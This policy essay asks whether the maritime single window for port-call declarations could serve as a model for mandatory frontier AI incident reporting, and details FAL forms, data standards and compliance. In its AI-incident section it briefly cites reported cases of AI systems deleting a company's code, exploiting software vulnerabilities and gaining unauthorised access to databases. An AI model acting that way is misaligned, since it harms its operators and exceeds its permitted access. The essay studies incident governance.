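# A single mandatory digital submission point for frontier AI incident reports: lessons from the Maritime Single Window

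## Ship declarations, AI incident reports and the argument that links them

A maritime single window is an electronic platform through which a ship gives a country's authorities all the information they require about a port visit, submitting each item only once. Governments have had to provide one since 1 January 2024 under the Convention on Facilitation of International Maritime Traffic (the FAL Convention), a 1965 treaty run by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. AI incident reporting is a much newer practice, in which a company that develops or sells AI systems notifies a public authority when a system has caused serious harm or, under some laws, has behaved in a way that makes such harm more likely.

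Ship declarations and AI incident reports are currently unconnected, but both require a firm to tell the state certain facts about an event, and often more than one office wants those facts. The shipping world has spent sixty years working out how to ask for them. Whether AI regulators could use the same approach depends on how similar the two kinds of report are.

### A port call and its paperwork

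A port call is a ship's arrival at, stay in and departure from a port. Several authorities require information for each call. Customs officers want to know about the cargo and the stores on board, such as fuel and goods for sale to passengers. Immigration officers want the names of the crew and passengers. The port health office asks whether anyone is ill, and the port needs the ship's particulars and its arrival and departure times. IMO's *Facilitation (FAL)* adds the police and the agricultural authorities to the list. Each statement of required facts is a declaration. The declarant is the person or firm legally bound to make it, and in practice the ship's master or agent usually signs.

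A ship may have to submit many declarations. IMO's *FAL declarations and certificates* has 13 entries, including a general declaration about the ship, a crew list, a manifest of dangerous goods, a declaration of health, security information and a notice of the waste the ship will leave ashore.

Much of the content repeats. An early text of the treaty, the Centre for International Law's *1965 Convention on Facilitation of International Maritime Traffic* (1965), lists the information that officials may require on each form. The ship's name and nationality appear on the general declaration, the cargo declaration, the crew list and the passenger list. The port and date of arrival recur almost as often. The text also limits how many copies officials may demand, to a total of 24 copies across seven documents when a ship arrives and 16 across five when it leaves. These limits were part of an effort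 to simplify the process, which suggests that earlier demands were heavier.

Before the treaty, there was no limit on the paperwork ports could demand. According to IMO's *History of Facilitation*, by the 1950s people in shipping saw this paperwork as a threat, no longer just an inconvenience. The number of documents varied from port to port, although the information in them was often identical. Some ports required translations into the local language, some required a consul's visa, and even the paper size differed. Countries had written their customs and immigration rules independently, so on a long voyage form after form called for, as IMO's *Convention on Facilitation of International Maritime Traffic (FAL)* puts it, "exactly the same information but in a slightly different way".

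IMO's *Maritime Single Window* cites an industry survey in which respondents spent an average of 191 minutes on the documents for each port call. In 64% of their calls, the port still wanted some or all of the submissions on paper.

The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore combined 16 forms into one online application, which now serves more than 550 shipping companies, according to its *Single Window Port Clearance*. The forms had belonged to the port authority, the immigration authority and the environment agency, according to Maritime Professional's *Singapore Launches digitalPORT@SG*. The port authority says the change saves up to 100,000 working hours a year, or at most about 180 hours per company. That figure was first given as a forecast at the launch, so it is better evidence of the expected saving than of the actual one.

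### Frontier developers, training runs and AI incidents

An AI model of the kind behind a modern chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model performs well on its training material. Lawmakers need a measurable way to identify the most powerful models, and several have chosen the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply.

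A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains models using more than a threshold amount of computation. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other material modification, and it covers a developer that has only started such a run. If a company runs 50,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold after about 58 days. A training run of this size is a planned industrial project with a start date and a budget.

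An AI incident is harder to define. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, borrow a working definition from safety science, in which an incident is an event that caused harm or a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. Their examples of actual harm include a financial scam that took $25.6 million with the help of AI, and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The second case would have been a near miss if an engineer had noticed the deletion command and stopped it in time. Wei and Heim distinguish both kinds of incident from a flaw, which is a weakness in a system that has not yet led to any event.

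Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares those in use and finds that most of the ones written for policy, including the European Union's, require actual harm, while others also cover harm that was only possible. The paper also raises the question of whether one fault in one model that hurts many people in many places is one incident or many, which has no obvious counterpart at a port.

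AI incidents have become more serious. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California is implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) cite models that found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. They write that risks from frontier systems had been hypothetical a year earlier.

A developer can tell a government about such things without making an incident report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, reserves "incident reporting" for formal notification and treats voluntary information sharing as separate. A company sharing information voluntarily might brief an agency informally on a new capability, or on early results from its own attempts to make a model misbehave. A mandatory window would receive formal notifications and might also receive training-run declarations, in which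 a developer tells an authority that it is training, will train or has trained a model above a compute threshold.

### The argument from analogy

Writers on AI governance often draw comparisons with older institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the nuclear comparisons and lists others, including civil aviation, climate science, particle physics and arms control. Shipping also comes up, but the comparisons concern IMO as an institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites IMO as a body that monitors whether governments adopt good regulations. It also mentions self-reporting of training runs, but as a separate, less intrusive option that it does not link to ships' forms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises IMO and its aviation counterpart for combining common standards with audits and accident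 investigation, but warns that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

None of these works discusses the single window as a template for AI incident reporting, and no other published work appears to do so. Wei and Heim drew lessons for AI from nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, but did not include ship clearance. The closest parallel in form is a European Commission plan for a single entry point for reports of cybersecurity incidents and data breaches. *Single reporting point for cyber incidents to be proposed by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) quotes the plan's slogan, "report once, share many", which would also suit a maritime single window. The argument examined below, which nobody has yet put forward as a proposal, has five premises.

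1. **Several authorities want the same facts.** Customs, immigration and port health all need to know which ship has come and from where. The AI counterpart would be an incident that a state safety office, a national regulator and a foreign government each require the developer to describe.
2. **Those facts fit fixed fields.** A nationality, a tonnage or a date of birth can go into a box, and every office will read it alike. An AI incident would have to come apart in the same way, into dates, model names, kinds of harm and so on.
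3. **Both sides can tell when a report is due.** A ship enters port or it does not, and the harbour master can see which. Developer and authority would need a trigger about as plain as that.
4. **The authority can check the report or withhold something the reporter wants.** An officer can go on board and count the crew. Under the 1965 treaty foreign seafarers have a right to go ashore, but only once the ship has completed its arrival formalities. An AI authority would need some similar means of looking, or something of its own to hold back.
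5. **Reporting costs the reporter little.** An accurate crew list takes some clerical time and gives away nothing that a rival shipping line could use. The premise holds for AI if a developer can describe an incident at a similarly small cost in staff hours, trade secrets and exposure to blame.

If all five hold, the argument runs, then one mandatory digital window would work for AI developers as it does for ships.

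Without premise 1, there is no duplication to remove and a single platform saves no one any work, although a common format might still let authorities compare cases. Without premise 2, the platform would only collect free-form prose. Premise 3 makes the duty enforceable, because an authority cannot penalise a late report if the two sides disagree about whether a report was due. Premises 4 and 5 both affect how honest reports are, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Reports that may bring lawsuits or help a competitor need much more policing than reports that have almost no downside for the filer.

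An analogy can only show that its conclusion is likely. Even if all five premises are true, they could leave out a sixth feature of shipping that the whole system depends on. If one premise is false, a single window might still suit training-run declarations but not incidents, or suit only some incidents.

### Faster trade or earlier warning

The word "works" in the conclusion is also vague. For ships, the window works if it does what its designers wanted, which was to speed things up. In the first article of the FAL Convention, governments undertake to expedite maritime traffic and prevent unnecessary delays. The rules that follow mostly restrain officials, who may ask only for essential information and must keep the number of items to a minimum. If a master makes an innocent, minor mistake in a form and catches it early, they must let him correct it without delaying the ship. IMO justifies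 these rules in terms of trade, observing that countries with more efficient clearance have better import and export figures. Well-run countries would probably show that correlation anyway, but IMO's use of it shows that the system is meant to help trade.

Incident reporting is meant to reveal dangers. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that timely reports are essential for public authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The European Commission's stated aims for its own reporting duty are to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust, and do not include saving developers' time.

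Even this second purpose involves tensions that ship clearance mostly avoids. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting for safety learning, which aims to prevent the next accident, from reporting for accountability, which aims to hold someone responsible for the last one. They find that few systems manage both. The two aims call for conflicting designs, since people who expect a fine are slow to volunteer what went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what an AI incident report should achieve. It might give enough detail to analyse causes, merely flag a case for investigators, or help reveal patterns across many cases, and each use requires different information.

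The contrast between the two purposes is not absolute, because some ship declarations also warn of danger. The health declaration can alert a port to an infectious disease, the dangerous goods manifest lists cargo that might burn or explode, and customs officers use advance cargo data to decide which shipments look risky. The 1965 treaty also lets officials ask for more than the usual information where they suspect fraud or see a grave danger to public health. But port doctors and customs officers did this work long before single windows existed, and they would still do it with paper forms if there were no window. The window gets the information to them with less effort from the ship. Evidence that a port saves its users thousands of hours therefore doesn't show that it catches more smugglers or stops more disease.

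A single platform for AI incident reports could likewise succeed by the maritime standard, sparing developers from describing the same incident to four agencies in four formats, while the agencies learned of no incident they would otherwise have missed. Conversely, a regulator might accept a slower and more laborious form if it revealed hidden failures. Reductions in paperwork are also easier to measure than improvements in detection. A port authority can count the forms it has abolished and ask shipping agents how long the new one takes, but an office that receives no AI incident reports for a year cannot tell from its own records whether nothing happened or nobody reported it.

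## What a single window is and how a port call passes through it

Governments and software firms have called many kinds of computer system a "single window". The usual definition comes from Recommendation 33, published in 2004 by UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body for trade procedures and electronic business. By 2017, loose use of the term had caused enough confusion that UN/CEFACT published a glossary, the *Technical Note on Terminology for Single Window*.

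### Definition

The United Nations' *Recommendation No. 33* (2020) defines a single window as a facility through which firms in trade and transport "lodge standardized information and documents with a single entry point" to meet all regulatory requirements for import, export and transit. Firms should submit each data element electronically only once. The earlier edition applied this rule only "if information is electronic", which allowed for paper submissions.

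UN/CEFACT identifies five elements in the definition: parties involved in trade and transport, standardised information, a single entry point, the fulfilment of regulatory requirements, and single submission of each data item. Because the fourth element is a government function, a single window also needs a government mandate. A private platform that helps firms prepare their forms does not qualify.

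IMO's *Resolution FAL.14(46)* (2022) replaced the whole annex to the FAL Convention, which contains the detailed rules and the Convention's own definition of a single window. The definition describes an environment for submitting standardised and harmonised information and declarations "to a single entry point, typically by electronic means". It omits completeness and single submission, but the annex requires both separately. Together, the two texts describe one electronic entry point where a reporter meets all its reporting duties for an event and submits each fact once.

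UN/CEFACT defines a single window from the user's perspective, so a country may run one for ship operators and another for importers, provided that a firm acting in one role never has to use two for the same operation. Names such as "customs single window" are a bad sign because they describe the office that receives the data, and a shipping company may then need a second window for a second office. Separate windows for cybersecurity and product safety reports would fail this test if an AI developer had to report the same incident through both.

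Four other arrangements resemble a single window, and a government could adopt any of them without having one.

A single window needs a shared format, which means that every authority accepts the same crew list in the same layout. But authorities can share a format without having a single window. If customs, immigration and the port each want their own copy by email, the master still sends the list three times.

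A shared database lets authorities read one another's records, but firms may still have to file with each office separately. A single window can work without a shared database by forwarding each item to the offices entitled to it. UN/CEFACT calls linked systems that pool their data a "single environment", in which single submission is optional.

A single window leaves customs, immigration and port health as separate bodies with separate powers, and each still makes its own decision about the ship. A single regulator would merge these offices, but it could still issue five overlapping forms.

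A web page that links to many forms saves some searching, but the agent still has to type the ship's name into every form. UN/CEFACT also excludes "information hubs", which explain official procedures but don't let users complete them.

### From electronic exchange to a compulsory window

The FAL Convention entered into force in 1967. On 8 April 2016, governments adopted the *Amendments to the Convention on Facilitation of International Maritime Traffic*, which made electronic exchange of declarations mandatory and took effect on 1 January 2018. IMO (2024) dates the duty to exchange clearance data electronically from 2019. Electronic exchange alone does not end duplication, because each office can still run its own system and ask for its own copy.

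IMO's Facilitation Committee, in which governments negotiate changes to these rules, took the further step on 13 May 2022. Its new annex was to enter into force on 1 January 2024 unless at least a third of the treaty's parties objected before 1 October 2023, so a government that did nothing accepted it. The main duties are these:

- Under Standard 1.3bis, public authorities "shall establish, maintain and use systems for the electronic exchange of information".
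- Under Standard 1.3quin, they "shall introduce arrangements to enable the provision of all the information required" to a single window by electronic means.
- Under Standard 1.3sext, they must combine or coordinate transmission so that a ship gives each fact a single time, and the fact is then "reused to the maximum extent possible".
- Under Standard 2.1.5, they "shall reuse the pre-arrival and pre-departure information" wherever a later procedure calls for the same facts.

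The last two state the once-only principle, under which authorities reuse a fact one of them already has instead of asking for it again. The words "to the maximum extent possible" weaken this principle, because an office with an old computer system can argue that reuse is not yet possible.

All four duties fall on governments. The treaty obliges a country to open a window, and the country then decides when to make ships use it. After publishing the technical specifications of a new system, authorities must allow at least 12 months for the transition and accept the information by other means in the meantime. They may not require ships to use a local service provider to transmit their data. A law that made AI developers report through one platform would need to require agencies to accept reports there as well as require developers to send them.

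The window does not seem to be required of all IMO member states, although IMO's website describes it that way. According to IMO's slides *Outcome of FAL 50* (2026), the convention has 132 parties, and 46 IMO members have not joined it. The parties account for almost 96% of the world fleet by tonnage, but that figure is a poor measure of how widely the requirement applies, because the duty to provide a window falls on countries with ports.

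### One port call, from first notice to departure

Suppose a container ship called the *Ansgar* leaves a foreign port on Monday with a crew of 20. It is due at Port Ellery at 6 a.m. on Friday. Three of its containers hold flammable paint. Port Ellery's government wants the ship's declarations 48 hours before arrival.

Real deadlines vary, and one shipmaster has complained of notices that start seven days before arrival. IMO recommends that the deadline not normally fall before the ship has left the country of departure, although short voyages may need an exception. Advance cargo data for customs follow the World Customs Organization's separate time limits.

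On Tuesday the master emails the ship's agent in Port Ellery the crew list, the list of stores, the health declaration, the security information and a notice of the waste the ship will put ashore. The shipping line's office sends the cargo manifest, which authorities must accept in place of a cargo declaration if it arrives electronically and contains the required facts. The agent logs in to the window with credentials that identify the firm, opens a record for this port call and submits everything under it. The agent enters the ship's name, registration number and expected arrival time only once.

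The software validates the record before any official looks at it. It checks that the agent has filled every compulsory field, that dates are possible and that the last port appears on the list of port codes. One sailor's nationality is missing, so the window returns the crew list at once and the agent corrects it. These checks catch malformed entries, but if the master had left a twenty-first person off the list, the software would have accepted the list. MarineLink's *IMO to Develop Comprehensive Digital Strategy* reports that in 2025 IMO's committee added verification functions to its guidelines for windows so that authorities would not have to repeat one another's checks.

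The window then sends the data to the relevant authorities. Customs receives the declarations of cargo, stores and the crew's dutiable belongings, and immigration receives the crew list. The port doctor receives the health declaration, and the harbour master receives the details of the ship's paint. All four receive the ship's identity and arrival time.

Each authority replies separately. The doctor has no objection, the harbour master assigns a berth away from the passenger terminal, and customs selects one container for inspection. At Port Ellery these replies appear in the window, but the annex only asks governments to consider sending decisions through it. A country can comply even if its window only receives declarations and officials reply by email.

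On Thursday bad weather delays the ship by five hours. The agent changes only the arrival time, and every office sees the new value. Authorities must allow such amendments, which are common. In the *Global Survey on the Administrative Obligations Set by Authorities for Port Calls* (2024), by the shipowners' association BIMCO and three partner bodies, 37% of respondents said they often or always had to update information before a call. For 19%, an update meant sending everything again.

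The *Ansgar* anchors outside the port at 11:20 on Friday and moves to her berth at two. Under the annex, she arrived at 11:20, because arrival is when a ship first comes to rest, whether at an anchorage or a dock. Even a trigger as simple as arrival needed a definition. At IMO's *Mandatory Maritime Single Window Symposium* (2023), Thomas Bagge of the Digital Container Shipping Association recalled that the association's nine members had six definitions of arrival when it began in 2019. Lawmakers who want a simple trigger for AI reports should expect at least as much trouble defining words such as "incident" and "discovery".

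An immigration officer boards and checks the crew against their passports. Customs inspects a container. In the annex, clearance covers permission for goods and people to enter the country and for the ship to enter or leave port. The crew can therefore be cleared to go ashore while one container waits on the quay.

The ship sails on Saturday afternoon with 60 new containers and one fewer sailor. The record already contains most of what the authorities need, so the agent adds only what has changed.

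| Declaration | Who receives it at Port Ellery | What the agent does at departure |
|---|---|---|
| General declaration | All authorities | Adds the departure time and next port |
| Crew list | Immigration | Marks the sailor who has left |
| Cargo declaration | Customs, harbour master | Declares the 60 new containers; cargo that stayed on board needs no new declaration |
| Ship's stores | Customs | Nothing for stores declared on arrival, if the country follows IMO's recommendation |
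| Crew's effects | Customs | Nothing |

On Sunday the *Ansgar* calls at Sandmouth, in the same country. Her operator has already given that state the required information and need not declare it again, and Sandmouth must keep any further formalities to a minimum. On Tuesday she reaches another country, where the agent starts with an empty record.

The once-only principle therefore applies only within each country. The annex does not require one government to pass a ship's data to the next. A master who answered BIMCO's survey had entered about 18 ports in a year and had to give each one the same ship information in that port's own format. China and Singapore have gone further than the treaty requires by exchanging electronic certificates between their windows, according to LISCR's *IMO FAL 50 Meeting Summary* (2026), from the Liberian ship registry. An AI developer that owed reports to California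 and to the European Union would be like a ship visiting two countries. Under rules like the maritime treaty's, it would have a window in each jurisdiction but no right to file once for both.

### Paper and outages

Submitting declarations on paper used to be a right and is now an exception. The annex defines a declaration as information that a ship provides electronically or, "in exceptional circumstances", by other means. Its list of definitions does not include exceptional circumstances, so governments decide what qualifies.

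If the window at Port Ellery had failed on Tuesday, the agent would have used whatever alternative the port had announced, perhaps a dedicated email address. Authorities must keep such alternatives ready and, as far as possible, make them public. If they decide that paper is the only option, they must accept any legible document, including one handwritten "in ink or indelible pencil".

Other papers remain outside the window. Officials may still ask to see inspection certificates and other documents that a ship must carry, on paper or in electronic form, and passengers still present passports.

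When a ship puts in only to land a sick or injured person and intends to leave again immediately, authorities may demand only the health declaration and, if they cannot do without it, the general declaration. They must waive deadlines and penalties. Urgent cases would make up a far larger share of reports to an AI incident office than of port calls, so an AI window would need an equivalent short form from the beginning.

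Outages can be long. A Montenegrin official at IMO's symposium described a 2022 cyberattack that put many government systems out of action for four months. The treaty made windows compulsory without mandatory cybersecurity measures, which IMO's committee approved only in March 2026, for adoption in 2027 and entry into force on 1 January 2029. Until then, a window holds crew lists and cargo details under whatever protection national law requires. The risk is greater for AI reports because the incident a developer needs to report may itself be a cyberattack, which might also hit the government's reporting platform.

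### How many countries comply

There appears to be no official count of working windows. IMO invites governments to describe their windows in an online database, and 42 countries had supplied information by June 2025, according to the *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. If all 42 are parties to the convention, they make up about a third of its parties. But a country can run a good window without submitting an entry, or submit one before its system is finished.

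*IAPH World Ports Tracker 2025* (Notteboom and Pallis, 2025) reports a higher figure, from a survey of members of the International Association of Ports and Harbors in March and early April 2025, some 15 months after the deadline. Of the 76 ports that answered, 53% were in countries with an operational window. Another 31% reported work at some stage between inception and implementation, and 16% reported no action or thought the question did not apply.

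The true share of countries is probably below 53%. Notteboom and Pallis describe the responding ports as typically front-runners in new technology, and several may be in the same country. An earlier survey by the same association, which a World Bank speaker cited at IMO's symposium, found that only 34% of ports complied with the convention in 2020, before the window became compulsory. The two figures therefore measure different things, though they are consistent with slow progress.

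BIMCO's survey, the source of the figures on time and paper that IMO quotes, describes conditions just before the deadline. Its 488 respondents, 78% of them shipmasters, answered between September and December 2023. They made about 80% of their submissions by email with attachments, and about 87% of them had not submitted their data through a maritime single window. That last figure may be too high, because a master could easily have used a window without knowing it. Several masters explained that they sent their information to an agent, who then entered it in the authorities' system.

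The treaty also limits which facts authorities may request, but four in ten respondents said that a port had asked for more than IMO's forms allow. Their examples included photographs of the crew, the average speed of the propeller and the colour of the hull. A single entry point does not stop such requests, and may make it easier to add another field.

Building a window takes time even for a small country. Antigua and Barbuda needed 19 months, with money and expertise from Norway. Montenegro, which has two international ports and fewer than a thousand ship arrivals a year, began work in 2014 and had only just signed a contract for the platform by January 2023. Speakers at the symposium blamed such delays more on habits inside government offices than on technology.

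IMO's own monitoring is still weak. LISCR records that when IMO's committee discussed indicators of progress in March 2026, some delegates objected that these would rely on what governments entered in the database, regardless of the state of the actual systems. The committee adopted the indicators as a starting point and agreed to add other evidence, such as surveys. IMO has since launched a survey, with responses due by 31 October 2026, according to IAPH's *IMO launches MSW survey*. At a workshop the same year, BIMCO (2026) concluded that many areas had seen progress but global consistency remained limited.

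### How much time the window saves

Measured savings are even scarcer. The 191 minutes per port call in BIMCO's survey is an average of respondents' own estimates, which ranged from 25 minutes to 12 hours. One respondent doubted that the question made sense, because officers prepare documents bit by bit over a long period. More importantly, the figure predates the deadline. A second survey with the same questions would show whether the time has fallen, but none appears to have been published.

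The most definite claim comes from Warsama Guirreh, who manages the shared computer system at Djibouti's port. He told IMO's symposium that the time to approve declarations had fallen from a few days to a few hours. He also said that, since the port digitised clearance requests in 2016, the harbour master can clear a ship in under an hour. Guirreh runs the system he was describing, and he gave no method or sample. Singapore's figure of 100,000 hours a year, as noted earlier, began as a forecast.

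Both ports also switched from paper to electronic forms when they replaced several submissions with one. Electronic filing saves clerks from carrying documents between offices, even if each office keeps its own website. Some of the time saved in Djibouti and Singapore therefore did not come from the single entry point, and neither port has published figures that separate the two effects. An AI developer would file electronically in any case, so it could gain only from having a single submission point.

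## How the ship-reporting data set is defined and kept current

The agent at Port Ellery had to enter the *Ansgar*'s name only once because every office there defined "ship's name" the same way and stored it in the same format. Governments first reached this kind of agreement for paper documents, settling on seven standard forms, FAL 1 to FAL 7, under the FAL Convention, and revised versions took effect on 1 January 2018, according to BIMCO (2018).

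The seven forms are the general declaration (FAL 1), the cargo declaration (FAL 2), the ship's stores declaration (FAL 3), the crew's effects declaration (FAL 4), the crew list (FAL 5), the passenger list (FAL 6) and the dangerous goods manifest (FAL 7). According to Port of Sunderland's *Understanding IMO FAL Forms* (2026), the contents of the cargo declaration include weights, the names of the shipper and receiver, and the bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the goods.

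### From boxes to data elements

Each fact on a form needs its own field if a computer, rather than a clerk, is to read it. On the paper cargo declaration, a single box holds the number and kind of packages, a description of the goods and their customs commodity code. An agent might write "200 drums paint 3208". The electronic version that IMO publishes splits this box into four data elements. The agent enters 200 as the number of packages, DR (for drum) as the package type, "paint" as the description and 3208 as the commodity code.

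The electronic cargo declaration has 29 elements, most of them marked with the number of the box they came from on the paper form. A few have no box, such as the code for a message's purpose, which shows, for example, whether the message is new or amends an earlier one.

The agreed list of elements, the IMO Data Set, is half of the IMO Compendium on Facilitation and Electronic Business, a reference work for people who build ship-reporting systems. The other half, the IMO Reference Model, is a data model that describes how the elements relate to one another. This is necessary because the same value can mean different things to software. The code for Singapore might stand for the port where a shipper loaded cargo, the port where the ship is registered or the port where a sailor came aboard. The model links the first to a consignment, the second to a registry and the third to a person.

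### The parts of a data element

Each element has a number, a name, a definition and a recommended format. Many also have a code list, which is a closed list of permitted values, or a business rule, which says how to fill in the field. These five come from the change list that IMO published for its 2020 edition:

| Number | Name | What it records | Format | Code list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO0140 | Ship IMO number | The number on the ship's certificate | an..7 | None |
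| IMO0108 | Port of arrival, coded | The port where the ship arrives | an5 | UN/LOCODE |
| IMO0139 | Ship gross tonnage | The tonnage on the ship's certificate | n..14,3 | None |
| IMO0203 | Visited affected area indicator | Whether the ship has been to an area the World Health Organization has identified as affected | n1 | 1 = yes, 0 = no |
| IMO0223 | Health status, coded | Whether a sick person recovered, is still ill or died | an..3 | R, I or D |

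In the format column, "n" means digits and "an" means letters or digits. A number alone gives the exact length, and a number after two dots gives the maximum. For example, a port code must have exactly five characters, while a ship's tonnage may have up to 14 digits, three of them after the decimal point.

IMO explains that the Compendium imposes no information requirements, so the FAL Convention or another regulation has to establish which facts a ship must report. The same data element can be mandatory in one declaration and optional in another.

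Business rules cover elements that depend on other elements. If the master answers 1 to the question about affected areas, for example, the declaration must also name the ports concerned. Software can enforce this by checking for a 1 in one field and a blank in the other, which requires no knowledge of disease.

A well-specified format can't make up for a bad definition. The 2020 list has an element for whether anyone has consulted a medical practitioner, but its definition, apparently copied from the line above, is whether anyone on board is ill now. Both questions take a 1 or a 0, so a computer would accept the answer to either.

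### Checking a ship, a port and a drum of paint

An IMO ship number has seven digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other six. Maritimafrica's *The IMO Ship Identification Number Scheme* works through the number 9074729. Multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and add the results:

(9 × 7) + (0 × 6) + (7 × 5) + (4 × 4) + (7 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 139

The total ends in 9, which matches the seventh digit, so the number passes. If the agent swaps the 4 and the second 7 and types 9077429, the total becomes 142, which ends in 2 instead of 9, so the window can reject the number at once.

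The calculation catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits. It also catches eight in nine single-digit errors, if all such errors are equally likely. It is weakest at the third digit, which is multiplied by 5. Changing that digit by an even amount changes the total by a multiple of ten, so the total's last digit stays the same. For example, the incorrect number 9054729 passes because its total, 129, also ends in 9.

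A window with access to a register of these numbers can catch that mistake by checking that the number exists and that the ship's name and flag match it. According to IMO, only S&P Global, a data company, assigns the numbers. S&P Global says users can find them on Equasis, a free public website, or in IMO's own database.

Port codes come from UN/LOCODE, a United Nations list that uses two letters for the country and three characters for the place, so Rotterdam in the Netherlands is NLRTM. The codes have no check digit, so software checks the length and then looks for the code on the list. A wrong code passes if it belongs to another real port, although a national window can at least reject a port of arrival in another country.

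Codes are also less ambiguous than names. IMO's usual format for a port's name is the port followed by the country, so "Portland, United States" could be in Oregon or Maine, but the codes USPDX and USPWM distinguish the two. For reports on ballast water, the business rules published by IMO add the state or province to the name. Under the same rules, free text should be avoided wherever a code is available.

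The *Ansgar*'s paint has the UN number 1263. A United Nations committee of experts assigns each four-digit UN number to a substance or group of substances, according to GS1 Australia's *United Nations Dangerous Goods Number*. Software can check that the number is on the committee's list and then compare it with the rest of the declaration. The IMDG Code, the international code for carrying dangerous goods by sea, lists each number with an official shipping name, as J. J. Keller's *Breakdown of the IMDG Dangerous Goods List* (2023) shows.

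Suppose the agent enters 1203, the number for petrol, for a cargo of paint. Paint and petrol are both in the hazard class for flammable liquids, so checking the class would not catch the error. But the name "paint" would not match the number, so the window could flag the entry.

Even a correct UN number may not be specific enough. For instance, paints of different flammability share the number 1263 but can be subject to different rules. NCB Hazcheck's *IMDG Coded Variant List* supplies additional codes so that the sender's and receiver's computers can confirm that their records refer to the same variant.

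In all three cases, the computer compares what the agent typed with something that another body fixed beforehand.

### One meaning in several formats

When IMO drew up its data set, other organisations already had standards for trade data. Customs offices had the World Customs Organization (WCO) data model, which grew out of a project that WCO took over from the G7 governments in January 2002, according to WCO's *Business guide*. UN/CEFACT had UN/EDIFACT, a family of compact message formats. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had ISO 28005, a standard for port clearance messages in XML, a text format that labels each value with a tag. Adopting any one of these everywhere would have forced users of the others to rewrite working software.

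IMO at first mapped each of its forms to UN/EDIFACT separately. An early edition of the Compendium, IMO's *FAL 5 Circ 35*, gives two options for the ship's stores declaration, one based on an inventory message and one on a customs cargo message. Two countries could therefore both follow the Compendium and still be unable to read each other's declarations.

In 2018, IMO's Facilitation Committee approved a new structure built around a reference data set, as PortCalls reported, and the first edition with that structure followed in 2019. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Invitation to industry bodies to develop and maintain technical standards* (2021) calls the data set "the core mechanism for ensuring interoperability" between the standards. IMO defines what each data item means, and the other bodies record where it goes in their own formats.

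For example, the UN number for paint is a four-digit field in the DGS segment of a UN/EDIFACT message, according to Stedi's *DGS Dangerous goods*. In an XML message, the same four digits would appear between two tags. A program that maps both positions to IMO's definition can convert one message into the other.

This approach saves more work as the number of formats grows. Translating directly between each pair of four formats requires six sets of correspondences, while linking each format to a common reference requires four. With ten formats, the figures are 45 and ten. IMO says that WCO, ISO and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the parent body of UN/CEFACT, have aligned their data structures with the Compendium. The European Union's data set, published by the Council of the EU, also gives IMO references for its elements.

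It is less clear how far governments must follow the Compendium. According to IMO's page on the forms, electronic declarations should follow the Compendium's guidelines and requirements. But according to its page on the single window, a Facilitation Committee resolution only encourages governments to use the Compendium "as far as practically possible". A country can therefore meet the treaty's main duties with a single window that uses local definitions.

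### Who changes the data set

The Facilitation Committee approves each edition, and its Expert Group on Data Harmonization prepares the changes. Industry can also propose changes. According to Ship Technology, BIMCO and the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members survey and certify ships, submitted a data set for emissions reporting after the committee's 2025 session.

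The committee meets about once a year and has approved a new edition at nearly every session since 2019. The current edition dates from March 2026 and replaced one IMO had issued less than a year earlier. The data set has grown quickly. Elements added in 2020 had numbers starting at IMO0198, and the business rules now refer to IMO0941.

Much of this growth has little to do with port clearance. IMO now lists 33 data sets, 12 of which correspond to declarations that belong in a maritime single window. The others cover subjects such as fuel deliveries, container inspections and the weather. IMO has plenty more material it could draw on, since its list of rules and publications relevant to ships in port runs to 66 pages, according to the Nautical Institute's *Facilitation of Maritime Trade Committee* (2026).

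New data sets can reuse existing elements without defining them again. IMO's log of changes for the 2026 edition shows that the ship's name now also appears in four more data sets, including the one for weather observations. The log also lists a seafarer's shoe size, blood type and eye colour as new elements, for a data set that IMO still seems to be drafting. A port that wanted these details would then have a ready-made way to request them.

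There seems to be no published estimate of what these changes cost software makers, but one example shows the kind of work involved. In 2020 IMO lengthened the code for a crew member's rank from three characters to five. A system built for three would reject or cut off a longer code until someone altered its database, input screens and message templates. The list of rank codes was still "to be defined" at the time, so developers had to make room for codes that nobody had yet agreed on.

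A change of meaning can do more harm because old software may keep running. Wind direction used to be defined in tens of degrees, so 27 meant 270 degrees, a west wind. The 2026 edition uses degrees, so 27 now means a wind from the north-north-east. A program that had not been updated would accept the number and report the wrong wind direction.

Valid ship numbers still have seven digits, but the Digital Container Shipping Association (DCSA) allows eight in its own standards in case IMO adopts a proposal to lengthen them, as DCSA's *IMO Ship Identification Number* explains. If the proposal succeeds, the check-digit calculation will presumably need another multiplier.

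Upkeep also costs IMO money. In March 2026 the committee agreed that maintaining the Compendium was permanent work and recommended funding it through IMO's regular budget starting in 2028, according to DNV's *IMO’s Facilitation Committee (FAL 50)*. An AI incident format would also need lasting funding, and probably more of it, because AI systems change faster than ships.

### What made agreement possible

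By 2019 governments had been using standard forms for half a century and had already argued about which facts a port could reasonably ask for. The experts who built the data set could therefore concentrate on how to define those facts and write them down.

The forms also describe things that change slowly. A ship keeps its IMO number for life, even when it gets a new name, owner or flag. Ports seldom move, and a substance such as diethyl ether (UN number 1155) stays the same from year to year.

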